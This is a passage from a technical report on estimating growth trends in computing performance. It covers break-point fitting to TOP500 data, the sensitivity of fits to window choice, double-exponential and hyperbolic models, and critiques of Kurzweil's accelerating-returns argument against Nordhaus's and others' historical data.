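y = a + b·t + d·max(0, t − τ).

Here y is the logarithm of performance and τ is the date of the break. Before τ the last term is zero and the slope is b. After τ the slope is b + d, so a negative d means growth has slowed. The analyst picks a trial value of τ, finds the best a, b and d by least squares, and records the total squared error. The analyst repeats this for every plausible date and takes the one with the smallest error as the estimate of τ.

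For the No. 500 machine on the June lists of 1993, 1999, 2005, 2007, 2008, 2009, 2013, 2014 and 2020, for example, the best break is in spring 2010, with a doubling time of 1.05 years before it and 1.90 years after it. Adding the June 2026 list moves the break to late summer 2011 and lengthens the later doubling time to 2.6 years.

One new data point has therefore changed the estimated date of a slowdown about fifteen years earlier. The model allows only one break, so a single bend has to fit both the slowdown around 2010 and the one after 2020. A model with two breaks would fit better, but adding a break always improves the fit, even when the data are pure noise. None of the nine or ten lists used here falls between 2009 and 2013, so the estimated month means little, and a serious analysis would use all 68 lists.

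Both estimates are later than 2008, the date given by Strohmaier and colleagues. According to TOP500, the entry level rose from 9.0 to 17.1 teraflop/s in the year to June 2009. That is a factor of 1.9, no slower than the old trend, which supports a later date. The socket count supports 2008, because its growth slowed then. An average over new machines can change before the entry level does, because older machines are still dropping off the list.

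Searching for the best break date almost always improves the fit, even if the growth rate never changed, so the improvement alone doesn't prove that there was a break. The ordinary significance threshold for a change of slope applies when the analyst chooses the date before looking at the data, and it is too lenient when a computer has searched thirty years for the most favourable date. One remedy is to simulate many series that grow at a constant rate with realistic scatter, search each for its best break, and count how often the improvement is at least as large as in the real data. The simulated series also have to reproduce the runs of identical values that occur when one machine holds first place for several lists. Because of these runs, 68 lists contain far fewer than 68 independent observations.

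### Choosing the window after seeing the data

People who pick a window by eye have the same problem and usually don't correct for it. The growth rate of performance at No. 500 up to June 2013 depends a good deal on the starting list. TOP500 gives an entry level of 4.005 teraflop/s for June 2007.

| Window for No. 500 | Doubling time (years) | Yearly factor |
|---|---|---|
| June 2007 to June 2013 | 1.31 | 1.70 |
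| June 2008 to June 2013 | 1.46 | 1.61 |
| June 2009 to June 2013 | 1.60 | 1.54 |

The entry level more than doubled between June 2007 and June 2008, a jump that a window starting in 2007 includes and one starting in 2008 leaves out. An author could give a respectable reason for either starting year, and so could choose 2007 to argue that progress had hardly slowed or 2008 to argue that it had slowed considerably.

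For the top-ranked machine, the growth rates are less sensitive to where the break is placed. Tianhe-2 was a large jump over Titan, so splitting the record at Tianhe-2 makes growth look faster before the split and slower after it. Splitting at Titan instead changes the doubling time from 1.05 to 1.07 years for the earlier period and from 2.16 to 1.95 years for the later one. Starting the later period at Tianhe-2 and ending it in November 2026 gives 2.23 years. The slowdown is large under all these choices, but the rate since 2013 is uncertain by more than a tenth, which makes any extrapolation from it uncertain too.

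A forecaster can limit the problem by choosing the window before fitting, or by publishing the results for every reasonable window. It also helps to have a reason for the break that doesn't come from the curve itself, such as slower growth in sockets or power.

It remains unclear which recent period to extrapolate. For No. 500, the next tenfold increase would take nine years at the growth rate since 2013, but eighteen at the rate since 2020. The shorter window is more up to date, but it includes the component shortage of 2026, which may be temporary.

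## What is a double exponential, and why might computing follow one?

A single exponential has one growth rate, so a forecaster whose data speed up or slow down has to choose which years to fit. A double exponential seems to remove that choice because its growth rate can change over time. Its equation is

log₁₀ P = a + b·e^(ct),

where P is performance, t is time in years and e is the constant 2.718. Performance is therefore ten raised to a power that itself changes exponentially, apart from the constant a. The straight line of a single exponential has two parameters, and this curve has three.

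The slope of the curve is the growth rate, in tenfold increases per year. Differentiating the equation gives

growth rate = bc·e^(ct).

The constant a drops out because it moves the whole curve up or down without changing its slope. Each year the growth rate changes by the same factor, e^c. If c is 0.03, the growth rate rises by about 3% a year and the doubling time shrinks by about 3% a year.

When b and c are both positive, growth keeps speeding up, and the doubling time halves every 0.693/c years. Further back in time, b·e^(ct) shrinks towards zero, so the curve flattens towards a floor of 10^a.

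When b and c are both negative, their product is still positive, so performance still rises, but by a smaller percentage each year. The term b·e^(ct) is negative and approaches zero, so performance approaches a ceiling of 10^a. This is called a Gompertz curve. Its growth can look explosive for a long time because the yearly gain in FLOP/s keeps increasing until performance reaches 37% of the ceiling.

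When c is close to zero, e^(ct) is approximately 1 + ct. The equation becomes log₁₀ P ≈ (a + b) + bct, which is a straight line with slope bc. A single exponential is therefore the limiting case of a double exponential with no bend. (If b and c have opposite signs, performance falls over time.)

### Hyperbolic growth

An accelerating double exponential is easy to confuse with hyperbolic growth, which becomes infinite at a finite date. The simplest hyperbolic curve is P = K/(T − t), where P is performance at time t, K is a constant and T is the date at which P becomes infinite. Performance doubles whenever the time left before T halves. With eight years left, the next doubling takes four years, the one after that two, then one, and so on, so infinitely many doublings fit into the eight years.

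Doubling times also shrink on an accelerating double exponential, but roughly in the proportions 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The sum of that series grows without limit, so infinitely many doublings would take infinitely long. Performance therefore becomes enormous but is finite at every date.

The two curves come from different strengths of feedback. Performance follows a single exponential if its percentage growth rate is constant, and a double exponential if that rate rises in proportion to the logarithm of performance, measured from the floor. If the rate rises in proportion to performance itself, the curve is a hyperbola.

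### Kurzweil's derivation

The best-known argument that computing should follow a double exponential comes from Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor and futurist. He sets it out in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, the appendix to his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. It uses two main quantities: V, the speed of computing per unit of cost, and W, the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers. Kurzweil first assumes that speed is proportional to knowledge, and that faster computers add to knowledge at a proportionally faster rate:

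V = c₁W and dW/dt = c₂V.

Substituting one into the other gives dW/dt = c₁c₂W. Knowledge grows at a constant percentage rate, and so does speed, which is a single exponential. Kurzweil then adds N, the resources that society devotes to computing, and assumes that they grow exponentially too. New knowledge now depends on how many computers there are as well as on how good each one is:

N = c₃e^(c₄t) and dW/dt = c₂NV.

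The percentage growth rate of knowledge is then c₁c₂c₃e^(c₄t), which itself rises exponentially. Integrating gives

W = W₀ exp((c₁c₂c₃/c₄)·e^(c₄t)),

which is a double exponential. Since V is proportional to W, speed per unit of cost follows the same kind of curve, and its c equals c₄, the growth rate of resources.

*The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) starts from the same assumptions but reaches a different formula, V = Ca × (Cb^(Cc·t))^(Cd·t). The exponents multiply to give t², so the growth rate rises by a constant amount each year rather than by a constant factor, as it would in a double exponential. Kurzweil nevertheless called the formula a double exponential. The 2005 appendix has the correct solution.

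The curve that he matched to the data is a true double exponential in both texts:

calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11).

In this report's notation, a is −11, b is 6, c is 0.0122, and t is in years since 1900. The doubling time falls from 4.1 years in 1900 to 2.2 years in 1950 and 1.2 years in 2000. These times roughly match Kurzweil's description of his 49 calculators and computers, in which speed per dollar doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and every year by 2001.

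### Testing the assumptions

Kurzweil gives no unit for knowledge and no data on it, so nobody can directly check whether speed is proportional to it. But eliminating knowledge from the equations gives dV/dt = c₁c₂NV, which means that the percentage growth rate of computing per dollar is proportional to the resources spent. If spending doubles, the growth rate should double too.

Kurzweil's own figures fail this test, so his model and his fitted curve can't both be right. The curve has a c of 0.0122, which in his model means that the resources devoted to computing grew by about 1.2% a year, or 3.4-fold over the twentieth century. The 2005 appendix puts those resources at about a trillion dollars a year. At 1.2% annual growth, they would have been roughly $280 billion in 1900, which is implausible because the leading machines then were the electromechanical calculators of the US census.

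Diminishing returns to spending would remove the contradiction. Suppose new knowledge depends on resources, N, raised to some power below one. The curve's c is then that power times the growth rate of resources. If spending had grown by 10% a year, the power would have to be about one-eighth, and doubling the resources would make computing grow only 9% faster. This version still produces a double exponential, but resources matter far less in it than in Kurzweil's.

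The link between knowledge and speed is more fragile. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, had used the same variables six years earlier in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999). He began by assuming that each addition to knowledge multiplies computer speed, so V = exp(W). If people add to knowledge at a steady pace, speed grows as a single exponential. If computers do the research, and knowledge grows in proportion to their speed, growth is hyperbolic, which means speed becomes infinite at a finite date. Speed also becomes infinite at a finite date if people and computers both contribute.

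Moravec thought the assumption was too optimistic. Some innovations, such as a better sorting algorithm and a more compact circuit, do multiply one another. But new knowledge can also make old knowledge obsolete, and searching a growing stock of knowledge may take more computing. He tried weaker links, and even V = W² gave an infinite result. Growth slowed to a single exponential only with V = W.

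Kurzweil set speed V equal to knowledge W and called this conservative, because innovations tend to multiply. Moravec's doubts suggest that the link could be weaker. If speed rises with W to the power 0.8, exponentially growing resources eventually produce only a single exponential, in which the growth rate of knowledge is five times that of resources. With any power above one, performance becomes infinite at a finite date. In this model, a lasting double exponential requires a power of exactly one, and nobody has measured the actual power.

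Kurzweil's second derivation uses the equation dW/dt = W + W·ln W. He justifies the W·ln W term by arguing that a network of n users is worth about n·log n, rather than the n² that the engineer Bob Metcalfe had proposed. The solution is again a double exponential. Kurzweil gives it as exp(e^t), but it should be exp(e^t − 1), which differs only by a constant factor. He rejects hyperbolic growth partly because matter and energy seem finite, and partly because past trends match a double exponential. Since he used the shape of the data to choose the equation, the equation is not independent evidence for that shape.

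Even if Kurzweil is right about computing per dollar, the speed of the fastest supercomputer would not follow quite the same curve, because it also depends on the machine's budget. Speed is computing per dollar multiplied by budget, so if budgets also grow exponentially, they add a term linear in time to the logarithm of performance, which the three-parameter formula lacks.

### Physical limits and budgets

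Critics object that no physical process can grow exponentially forever, let alone faster than exponentially. Kurzweil agrees that no single technology can. In his 2001 essay, he described each technology as following an S-curve, with slow growth, then fast growth, then a plateau, and he expected Moore's Law to end by 2019. But he argued that a new technology takes over when an old one plateaus, as had already happened at least four times, and that the ultimate limits set by matter and energy were more than a century away. *Exponential Laws of Computing Growth* (Denning and Lewis, 2017) similarly argues that companies sustain exponential growth by switching to new technologies when returns on the current ones diminish.

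Processor clock speeds partly support this reply. *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology*, by Luke Muehlhauser and Lila Rieber, reports that clock speeds stopped growing exponentially in 2004, but the number of transistors per chip kept growing. Kurzweil's 2005 book included an industry roadmap's projection of clock speeds to 2016, and actual speeds fell well short of it.

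Nothing similar made up for the slowdown in memory chips. Muehlhauser and Rieber quote a textbook in which John Hennessy and David Patterson write that the capacity of DRAM, a computer's main working memory, quadrupled every three years for two decades. From 1998 it doubled only every two years, and between 2006 and 2010 it doubled just once.

A succession of technologies can explain why growth continues, but the growth rate rises only if each new technology improves faster than the one it replaces. Muehlhauser and Rieber found that computations per dollar kept growing exponentially after clock speeds stalled, which is evidence of continued growth but not of a rising growth rate.

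An exchange between Kurzweil and Ilkka Tuomi, who disputed the claim that computing had grown exponentially, shows how easily enormous growth can be confused with exponential growth. As Muehlhauser and Rieber recount it, Kurzweil answered by comparing a computer he had used in 1967, which cost several million dollars and ran a quarter of a million instructions per second, with one he had recently bought for $2,000 that ran a billion. But Tuomi was using "exponential" in its strict sense and had not denied that progress was enormous. Comparing two machines can't show whether growth was exponential in that sense, because a straight line and a curve bending in either direction fit two points equally well.

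Budgets are also a limit. Spending on computing can grow faster than the economy only until it reaches the largest share of the economy that people will pay for. After that, it can grow only as fast as the economy. This growth would still be exponential, so Kurzweil's equations would still give a double exponential, but with a small c.

The supercomputer lists can't show whether the world's spending on computing has reached that stage. The top machine's power draw is growing more slowly, which suggests tighter budgets for single supercomputers. But Tom's Hardware reports that vast amounts of computing hardware now go to AI data centres instead of traditional supercomputers, so total resources may be growing quickly while supercomputers receive a smaller share.

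### Two curves through three points each

A double exponential has three parameters, so three machines are enough to determine it. Let y₁, y₂ and y₃ be the logarithms of their speeds at times t₁, t₂ and t₃. Subtracting one equation from another removes a, and dividing the differences removes b:

(y₃ − y₂)/(y₂ − y₁) = (e^(ct₃) − e^(ct₂))/(e^(ct₂) − e^(ct₁)).

The left side is known, and the only unknown on the right is c, which a computer can find by trial. Simple arithmetic then gives b and a.

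One natural choice of three machines is the Cray-1, which Los Alamos installed in 1976, before the TOP500 existed; the CM-5 of June 1993; and Tianhe-2 of June 2013. The Cray-1 could complete one addition and one multiplication in every 12.5-nanosecond clock tick, which *The CRAY-1* converts to a maximum of 160 megaflop/s. The alternative is to drop the Cray-1 and add LineShine, the leader in June 2026. In the table, t = 0 is June 1993, and the Cray-1 is dated to mid-1976.

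| | Cray-1, CM-5, Tianhe-2 | CM-5, Tianhe-2, LineShine |
|---|---|---|
| c, per year | +0.034 | −0.043 |
| b | 5.80 | −10.00 |
| a | 4.97 | 20.77 |
| Limit of the curve | floor of 94,000 FLOP/s | ceiling of 5.9 × 10^20 FLOP/s |
| Doubling time in June 1993 | 1.51 years | 0.70 years |
| Doubling time in June 2013 | 0.76 years | 1.66 years |

The same formula gives an accelerating curve when fitted to one set of machines and a levelling one when fitted to the other. Both curves pass through the CM-5 and Tianhe-2, so they have the same average growth rate between 1993 and 2013, but by June 2013 the doubling time on the levelling curve is more than twice as long as on the accelerating one.

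The value of c for the accelerating curve depends on the date and speed used for the Cray-1. Dating the machine to January 1976 raises c from 0.034 to 0.036. A larger problem is that the Cray-1's 160 megaflop/s is a theoretical peak, whereas the other two speeds are Linpack measurements. Using peak speeds for all three machines (131 gigaflop/s for the CM-5 and, according to TOP500's *June 2013* (2013), 54.9 petaflop/s for Tianhe-2) lowers c to 0.027. The curve still accelerates, but about a fifth of the original c came from mixing peak and Linpack speeds.

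Both curves pass exactly through their three points, but this is no evidence for either, because a double exponential can pass through any three points at which speed keeps rising. Testing them requires data from further machines, so the next table compares them with other No. 1 machines. It also includes the single exponential that passes through the CM-5 and Tianhe-2. The Earth Simulator's speed comes from TOP500 (2003), and Jaguar's from R&D World.

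| Machine | Measured speed | Accelerating curve | Single exponential | Levelling curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth Simulator, June 2003 | 35.9 teraflop/s | 14.5 | 45.0 | 182 |
| Jaguar, November 2009 | 1.76 petaflop/s | 1.54 | 3.16 | 6.69 |
| LineShine, June 2026 | 2.20 exaflop/s | 114,000 | 186 | 2.20 (fitted) |

The accelerating curve comes close to Jaguar, but it overshoots LineShine by a factor of about 52,000. The levelling curve is five times too high for the Earth Simulator and nearly four times too high for Jaguar. It fits those years badly because the performance of the No. 1 machine grew at a fairly steady rate until 2013 and then slowed sharply, whereas a Gompertz curve spreads the slowdown over the whole period. The fitted curve therefore starts with a doubling time of only 0.70 years in 1993.

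No double exponential can pass through all four machines used in the two fits. Speed grew tenfold every 6.6 years between the Cray-1 and the CM-5, every 3.5 years between the CM-5 and Tianhe-2, and every 7.2 years between Tianhe-2 and LineShine. The growth rate therefore rose and then fell, but the growth rate of a double exponential, bc·e^(ct), must either rise or fall throughout.

### Why the parameters are hard to estimate

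Least squares has a direct formula for a straight line but none for a double exponential, because c is in the exponent. Fitting software therefore starts with guesses for a, b and c and improves them step by step.

Poor starting guesses can make the search fail. If c starts at exactly zero, e^(ct) equals 1 in every year, so only the sum of a and b affects the curve and the software can't separate them. Starting c with the wrong sign is also a problem. To keep the growth rate bc steady, b has to grow without limit as c approaches zero, then switch from a huge positive number to a huge negative one as c turns negative. A search that starts with an accelerating curve may therefore never reach one that levels off, even if that fits best.

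A safer method is to try many values of c and keep the one with the smallest total squared error, as in the search for the date of a break. For each c, the analyst calculates x = e^(ct) for every list and fits a straight line of y against x to get a and b. The three-point solutions above can also serve as starting values, as long as the analyst tries both.

Even a successful search may leave the ceiling very uncertain, because a and b are strongly correlated. Raising one and lowering the other, with a small adjustment to c, leaves the curve almost unchanged over the recorded years. For the levelling curve, replacing Tianhe-2 with Titan, which led the list six months earlier, moves b from −10.0 to −10.9 and a from 20.8 to 21.7. Since a is the logarithm of the ceiling, this raises the ceiling about eightfold, to 4.9 × 10^21 FLOP/s.

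Smaller changes also move the ceiling. Dating LineShine to the November 2026 list instead of the June one lowers it by about a third, to 3.8 × 10^20. Using peak speeds for all three machines gives 3.6 × 10^20, which would put the ceiling on peak speed below the ceiling on measured speed.

Rewriting the equation makes the source of the uncertainty clearer:

log₁₀ P = m + s·(e^(c(t − t₀)) − 1)/c.

Here m is the logarithm of performance at a chosen date t₀, and s is the growth rate at that date. The curve is the same as before, but this form approaches a straight line smoothly as c approaches zero, so a search for the best fit can move between positive and negative values of c. The data determine m and s fairly well if t₀ is near the middle of the record. When c is negative, the logarithm of the ceiling is m + s/|c|, so a small error in c can change the estimated ceiling a lot.

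On the levelling curve, s in June 2026 is 0.104 tenfold increases a year and |c| is 0.043, which puts the ceiling 2.4 powers of ten above LineShine, or at 270 times its speed. Halving |c| would raise the ceiling to about 73,000 times LineShine's speed, but would increase growth over the ten years after June 2026 only from 7.0-fold to 8.7-fold, a difference that a single new machine could obscure.

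## Do longer records of computing show accelerating growth?

In the three-machine fits above, the bend in the accelerating curve comes from the Cray-1 of 1976. Researchers have also assembled much longer records, some beginning with mechanical calculators. A few track speed, as the TOP500 does, but most track speed per dollar, which excludes gains from larger budgets.

### Six records of information technology

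In *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (2011), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues tested six data series that Koh and Magee published in 2006. Three measure physical performance: data stored per unit of volume, bandwidth, and calculations per second. The other three measure how much storage, bandwidth and calculation a 2004 dollar buys. Five of the six reach back to the nineteenth century.

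The computing data therefore come in both forms, speed and speed per dollar. The unit of speed is a million instructions per second (MIPS), where an instruction is one elementary step of a program. The machines range from mechanical calculators through vacuum-tube and transistor computers to integrated-circuit machines, which include both personal computers and supercomputers. Koh and Magee published in 2006, so the data end no later than that year, before growth slowed at either the top or the bottom of the TOP500 list.

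Koh and Magee had fitted straight lines to the logarithms and treated all six trends as roughly exponential. When Nagy and colleagues examined the errors around those lines, they found that the trends were not straight and that errors at different dates were not independent. They replaced the line with a more flexible curve,

y(t) = (1 + λ(α + βt))^(1/λ),

where y is performance, t is time, and the data determine α, β and λ. As λ approaches zero, the curve becomes a single exponential. A positive λ means slower growth than that. A negative λ means hyperbolic growth, and the simple hyperbola K/(T − t) is the case λ = −1. On a hyperbola of this family, the doubling time falls along a straight line. If λ were −0.05, for instance, it would shorten by about three and a half years per century.

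They also let the errors at dates t and t′ have a correlation of exp(−|t − t′|/ρ), which shrinks as the dates get further apart. Record machines from the same period tend to fall on the same side of a trend line, so a test that treats them as independent overstates the certainty of its result.

Even with this allowance, λ was statistically significantly below zero in all six series, so Nagy and colleagues rejected the single exponential every time. They then fitted two exponentials that meet at a break, using the break date that best fit the data. A likelihood-ratio test, which compares how probable the data are under each model, again rejected the single exponential in all six. This second test may reject the single exponential too easily because it involves a search for the best break date, a weakness the test on λ doesn't have.

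The last curve they tried was Kurzweil's double exponential. On a measure that penalises extra parameters, the two-piece curve scored better than the hyperbola in five of six series, and the double exponential scored worse than the hyperbola in four. The differences were too small to rank the three curves. The study is therefore good evidence that growth was not constant over the whole period, but weak evidence for any particular accelerating curve.

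The paper also suggests a reason growth might accelerate. If an innovation needs many separate advances and arrives only when the last is ready, its arrival date follows one of three standard probability distributions. With some assumptions about cost, these lead to hyperbolic, exponential or slower growth. The theory allows all three, and the researchers chose hyperbolic growth only because of the data.

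Nagy and colleagues doubted that the trends could last. Hyperbolic growth has to break down before performance becomes infinite, and they thought that physical limits or the cost of chip factories, which by one account was doubling every three years, might end it sooner. The dates at which the fitted hyperbolas become infinite were too uncertain to be meaningful. They also warned that a curve fitted to past data may not predict later data. They expected the two-piece curve to predict especially badly, because a trend that has changed once can change again.

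Some of the same researchers later compared forecasting rules across many industries. According to Scientific American's *Moore's Law Found to Apply Beyond Transistors*, Wright's law, which ties falling costs to cumulative production, was the most accurate. Moore's law, here meaning a plain exponential in time, was nearly as accurate for forecasts over a few decades. A single exponential can therefore approximate growth well for a few decades and still fail over a century.

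Published fits of a double exponential to supercomputer speed seem to be rare. The speed series in Nagy and colleagues comes closest, since its later machines include supercomputers, but their fit also depends on calculators and early computers.

### Nordhaus and the break around 1944

The economist William Nordhaus interpreted a similar history as near-stagnation followed by rapid growth. His *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007) compiles the speed and cost of 253 devices, from calculation by hand to the computers of 2006. He measured speed relative to a person who takes seven seconds to add two five-digit numbers and 80 seconds to multiply them. By 2006, computers were about two trillion times as fast as that person, and the cost of a calculation had fallen by a factor of about seven trillion.

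Almost all of this progress happened after the Second World War. Nordhaus estimated that the mechanical calculators of the 1920s and 1930s were perhaps ten times as capable as a skilled clerk. He searched for the year that best divides the record into two trends and found 1944, although neighbouring years fitted almost as well. Before 1945 the cost of computing fell by 0.6% a year, with a standard error of 1.0 percentage points, so the data are consistent with no progress in that period.

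Kurzweil's curve for speed per dollar rises about 6,000-fold between 1900 and 1940, whereas even the top of the margin of error in Nordhaus's estimate gives less than a threefold gain over forty years. They therefore disagree about the data as well as the curve. This may be partly because Nordhaus included the cost of running a machine.

Nordhaus also estimated a separate rate for each decade after 1945. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) extends his approach to 2022, using processor prices and scores on SPEC, a standard set of test programs. The table shows these rates as doubling times for speed per dollar and compares them with Kurzweil's curve, as printed in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*. CPUs are general-purpose processors, measured here by their throughput on floating-point programs, and GPUs are graphics processors.

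| Period | Hardware | Measured doubling time (years) | Kurzweil's curve at mid-period (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–1955 | Computers | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 1955–1965 | Computers | 1.6 | 2.0 |
| 1965–1975 | Computers | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| 1975–1985 | Computers | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| 1985–1995 | Computers | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| 1995–2006 | Computers | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 2000–2005 | CPUs | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 2005–2015 | CPUs | 2.9 | 1.1 |
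| 2015–2022 | CPUs | 7.2 | 1.0 |
| 2006–2015 | GPUs | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| 2015–2022 | GPUs | 3.7 | 1.0 |

Growth slowed for three decades after the war, sped up sharply around 1985, and slowed again after 2005. The doubling time on Kurzweil's curve shortens throughout, so the curve misses both slowdowns. Nordhaus could not explain the first slowdown or date it precisely, and the drop in the growth rate at 1975 falls just short of ordinary statistical significance. The increase at 1985 is far too large to be chance.

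Data up to 2006 can show acceleration even without any pre-war machines. In Nordhaus's data, the cost per computation fell by 37% a year from 1945 to 1980 and by 64% a year afterwards, measured in natural logarithms. At those rates, the cost halved every 1.9 years in the first period and every 1.1 years in the second. This is consistent with the result of Nagy and colleagues, whose data end at about the same time.

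The later slowdown is clear for both kinds of chip, though its date depends on the measure. Coyle and Hampton date it to the mid-2010s "but not earlier" in their abstract, and to 2010 in the journal version, *21st century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023). The regressions in the working paper, however, show a statistically significant slowdown in cost improvement after 2005 on three of the four SPEC benchmarks, but throughput per processor kept growing at about its old pace until 2015. The cost figures cover chips, not whole computers, and SPEC results come mainly from high-end servers, so the rows for CPUs do not exactly continue those for computers.

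### Telling a break from a bend

A single break in the growth rate and a smooth acceleration can look alike because a double exponential is nearly flat in its early years and steep in its later ones. Suppose, for example, that speed per dollar stays constant from 1885 to 1945, then grows tenfold every five years until 2005, a total rise of twelve powers of ten. If the data are spread evenly over the 120 years, the best-fitting double exponential misses this broken line by a factor of about five on average. Real machines from the same year can differ in speed per dollar by more than that.

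The two curves diverge quickly beyond the end of the data. At the end of the record, the double exponential is growing about twice as fast as the broken line, and ten years later it is more than 10,000 times as high.

The growth rate after the supposed break is one way to tell a single break from smooth acceleration. The rate should stay constant if there was only a break, but keep rising by the same percentage each year if growth accelerates smoothly. Nordhaus's rates by decade suggest several changes of pace, some up and some down, which fits neither pattern.

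Long runs of errors in the same direction are also a sign that a curve has the wrong shape. In the invented example, the smooth curve is about 33 times too high in 1945, too low in the middle of the growth period, and too high again at the end. *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity*, a discussion of world economic growth, makes the general point that standard tests assume errors are independent, and that most wrong models violate this assumption.

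Nagy and colleagues allowed for correlated errors, which makes this sign harder to use. The allowance is reasonable, because machines from one period do cluster above or below the trend. But the model can then fit a run of misses around a real break as ordinary correlated noise, which may be one reason their three accelerating curves scored so similarly.

Better pre-war data would help more than a more sophisticated test. A smooth acceleration like Kurzweil's requires computing per dollar to have grown by a factor of thousands between 1900 and 1940, while a break in 1944 requires it to have hardly changed. These claims differ so much that researchers could decide between them with even rough prices and speeds for a few dozen calculators, if they agreed on which costs to count.

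### Kurzweil's chart in 2023

A 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, *Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance*, argued that Kurzweil's accelerating trend in speed per dollar had continued. It added one graphics card to Kurzweil's chart, the AMD RX 7600, which cost $269.99 and had a peak speed of 21.4 teraflop/s. The post said that machines between 1995 and 2023 also lay near the trend, but did not show data for them. Its double exponential had a doubling time of 0.93 years in 2023, compared with two to three years in other recent studies. The post attributed the difference to those studies' short fitting windows, which it said capture only one technology as it matures.

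The author projected that by 2030 computing would become about ten times cheaper on a single exponential and about a thousand times cheaper on the double exponential. The first figure implies a doubling time of 2.1 years. The second requires ten doublings in seven years, or one every 0.7 years, which is faster than the author's own curve. At a constant 0.93 years per doubling, the gain would be about 185-fold. If the doubling time also shortened at the slow rate of Kurzweil's curve, the gain would be about 230-fold. When a commenter asked how the curve could give a thousandfold gain, the author replied that the fit was "eyeballed" to Kurzweil's curve and that the number was rough.

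The new data point is also well below Kurzweil's printed formula, which gives about 10^16 calculations per second per $1,000 at the start of 2023. The RX 7600 offers 8 × 10^13 FLOP/s for that money, about 130 times less. The formula reached that level in 2016, so the card is about seven years behind it. The gap is easy to overlook on a chart that covers 21 powers of ten, because it takes up only a tenth of the height.

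The author later added a table of other chips. The best was Nvidia's H100, at 1.29 × 10^14 operations per second per $1,000, but only with 8-bit numbers. One commenter objected that the table mixed incompatible figures. The entry for Nvidia's RTX 4090 was its speed on general-purpose arithmetic, about 83 teraflop/s, whereas the H100 figure came from special circuits that multiply matrices. On similar circuits, the RTX 4090 has a theoretical peak of 1,321 trillion 8-bit operations per second, 16 times its entry in the table. That peak relies on a shortcut that skips some multiplications by zero, and it still puts the card 13 times below Kurzweil's formula. These 8-bit speeds can't be compared with Linpack results, which use 64-bit arithmetic.

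A former chip designer made the most damaging objection, using a public table of costs. Speed per dollar improved more than a hundredfold in the six years to 2003, but the next two hundredfold improvements took nine and eleven years. The doubling time therefore lengthened from about 0.9 years to 1.4 and then 1.7, whereas a double exponential with a rising growth rate requires it to shorten. The designer also pointed to the slower growth of the TOP500 since about 2013.

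Other commenters asked for a theoretical reason to use a double exponential, and noted that transistors can't be smaller than atoms and that erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy. The author replied that the chart shows speed per dollar, so cheaper manufacturing could keep the trend going even if chips stopped getting faster. This is possible for a while. Another commenter reported that Nvidia was keeping 80–90% of the sale price of its scarce GPUs as profit, which suggests that prices had room to fall, but cutting a profit margin lowers the price once and can't sustain a rising growth rate.

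The post also claimed that anyone who had used a single exponential for a ten-year forecast in the past century would have been consistently wrong. The author meant that such forecasts would have been too low, but by Nordhaus's figures they would often have been too high. Extending the growth rate of 1945–1955 to 1985 gives a speed per dollar about 33 times too high. A commenter asked what happened when the author tested the curve on earlier data, and the author's reply included no such test.

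Other people have judged the trend by eye and seen no acceleration. Muehlhauser and Rieber found continued exponential growth in Koh and Magee's series for MIPS per dollar, which they extended with newer processors. They chose this series over a later version of Kurzweil's chart, which ran to 2010, because they could not find the chart's sources or tell whether he had adjusted it for inflation.

### Joining old machines to new ones

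All these long records combine measurements that different people made in different ways. A calculator from 1900 can't run a modern benchmark, so Nordhaus used addition times for machines up to about 1944. For later machines he used instruction rates and formulas that combine arithmetic speed with features such as memory size and word length. From the 1980s he used test programs. Many early machines could not multiply, so he assumed their operators multiplied by repeated addition. Estimates for the same early machine differed by up to a factor of three.

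Nordhaus switched measures around 1944, at about the same time as the break in the trend, but the switch is unlikely to have created the break. A faulty conversion would produce a single jump, whereas the growth rate stayed high for decades. He also found that addition speed alone grew at almost the same rate as his full index from 1900 to 1978. In a separate check, he timed additions and multiplications directly on a modern personal computer and found it 470 billion times as fast as hand calculation, compared with 410 billion times on the index.

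Growth rates from modern benchmarks can differ more over short periods. Nordhaus compared two sets of test programs on the same 30 personal computers, sold over eleven months. Performance per dollar grew by 38% a year on one set and 24% on the other, and he could not explain the difference.

The effect of an error on a double exponential fit depends on its date as well as its size. For a curve through the values of Kurzweil's formula for 1900, 1950 and 2000, understating the speed of the 1950 machine by a factor of three raises c, the yearly rise in the growth rate, by 24%. Overstating the speed of the 1900 machine by the same factor raises c by 16%, and overstating that of the 2000 machine raises it by 8%. Errors in the middle of the record therefore affect c the most, and that is where researchers usually have to switch from one measure to another.

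Units can cause much larger errors. AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* notes that the cost axis on a chart in the earlier, 2001 version of Nordhaus's study differs from other sources by about seven powers of ten, apparently because of a labelling mistake. The mistake doesn't affect growth rates within the chart, but adding newer machines from another source would create a false jump of about ten-million-fold.

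The choice of machines can also distort the measured growth. Nagy and colleagues, like Koh and Magee, kept only record-setting machines, those that outperformed all earlier ones. Researchers using this method need to find only the best machines, but they can choose only from those whose data survive. Nordhaus found performance data for just 32 technologies from before 1940 and considered 12 of them reasonably reliable. If the surviving data become more complete over time, they are more likely to include the exceptional machines of later years, which makes progress appear faster than it was. A single bad entry can also create a false record. Nagy and colleagues removed a supercomputer from 2001 after Magee confirmed that its data were wrong.

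Using every machine instead of only record-setting ones avoids selection bias, but changes in the mix of machines can then distort the measured growth. The median speed in Nordhaus's data grew by 25% a year between the 1960s and the 1970s, then by 8% a year between the 1970s and the 1980s. Median memory fell by half over the second interval, which suggests that many small computers had entered the sample. Growth in the speed of large computers probably slowed much less.

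Extending the TOP500 backwards raises the same difficulties, as the Cray-1's peak speed did in the fit above. If peak speeds are not available for every machine, an analyst can add a constant to the equation for machines whose recorded speed is a peak, and estimate it along with a, b and c. This works only if the data include both measures for some years. If every early speed is a peak and every later one is a Linpack result, a change in the constant can partly offset a change in the curve's bend, so a fit can't reliably separate the two.

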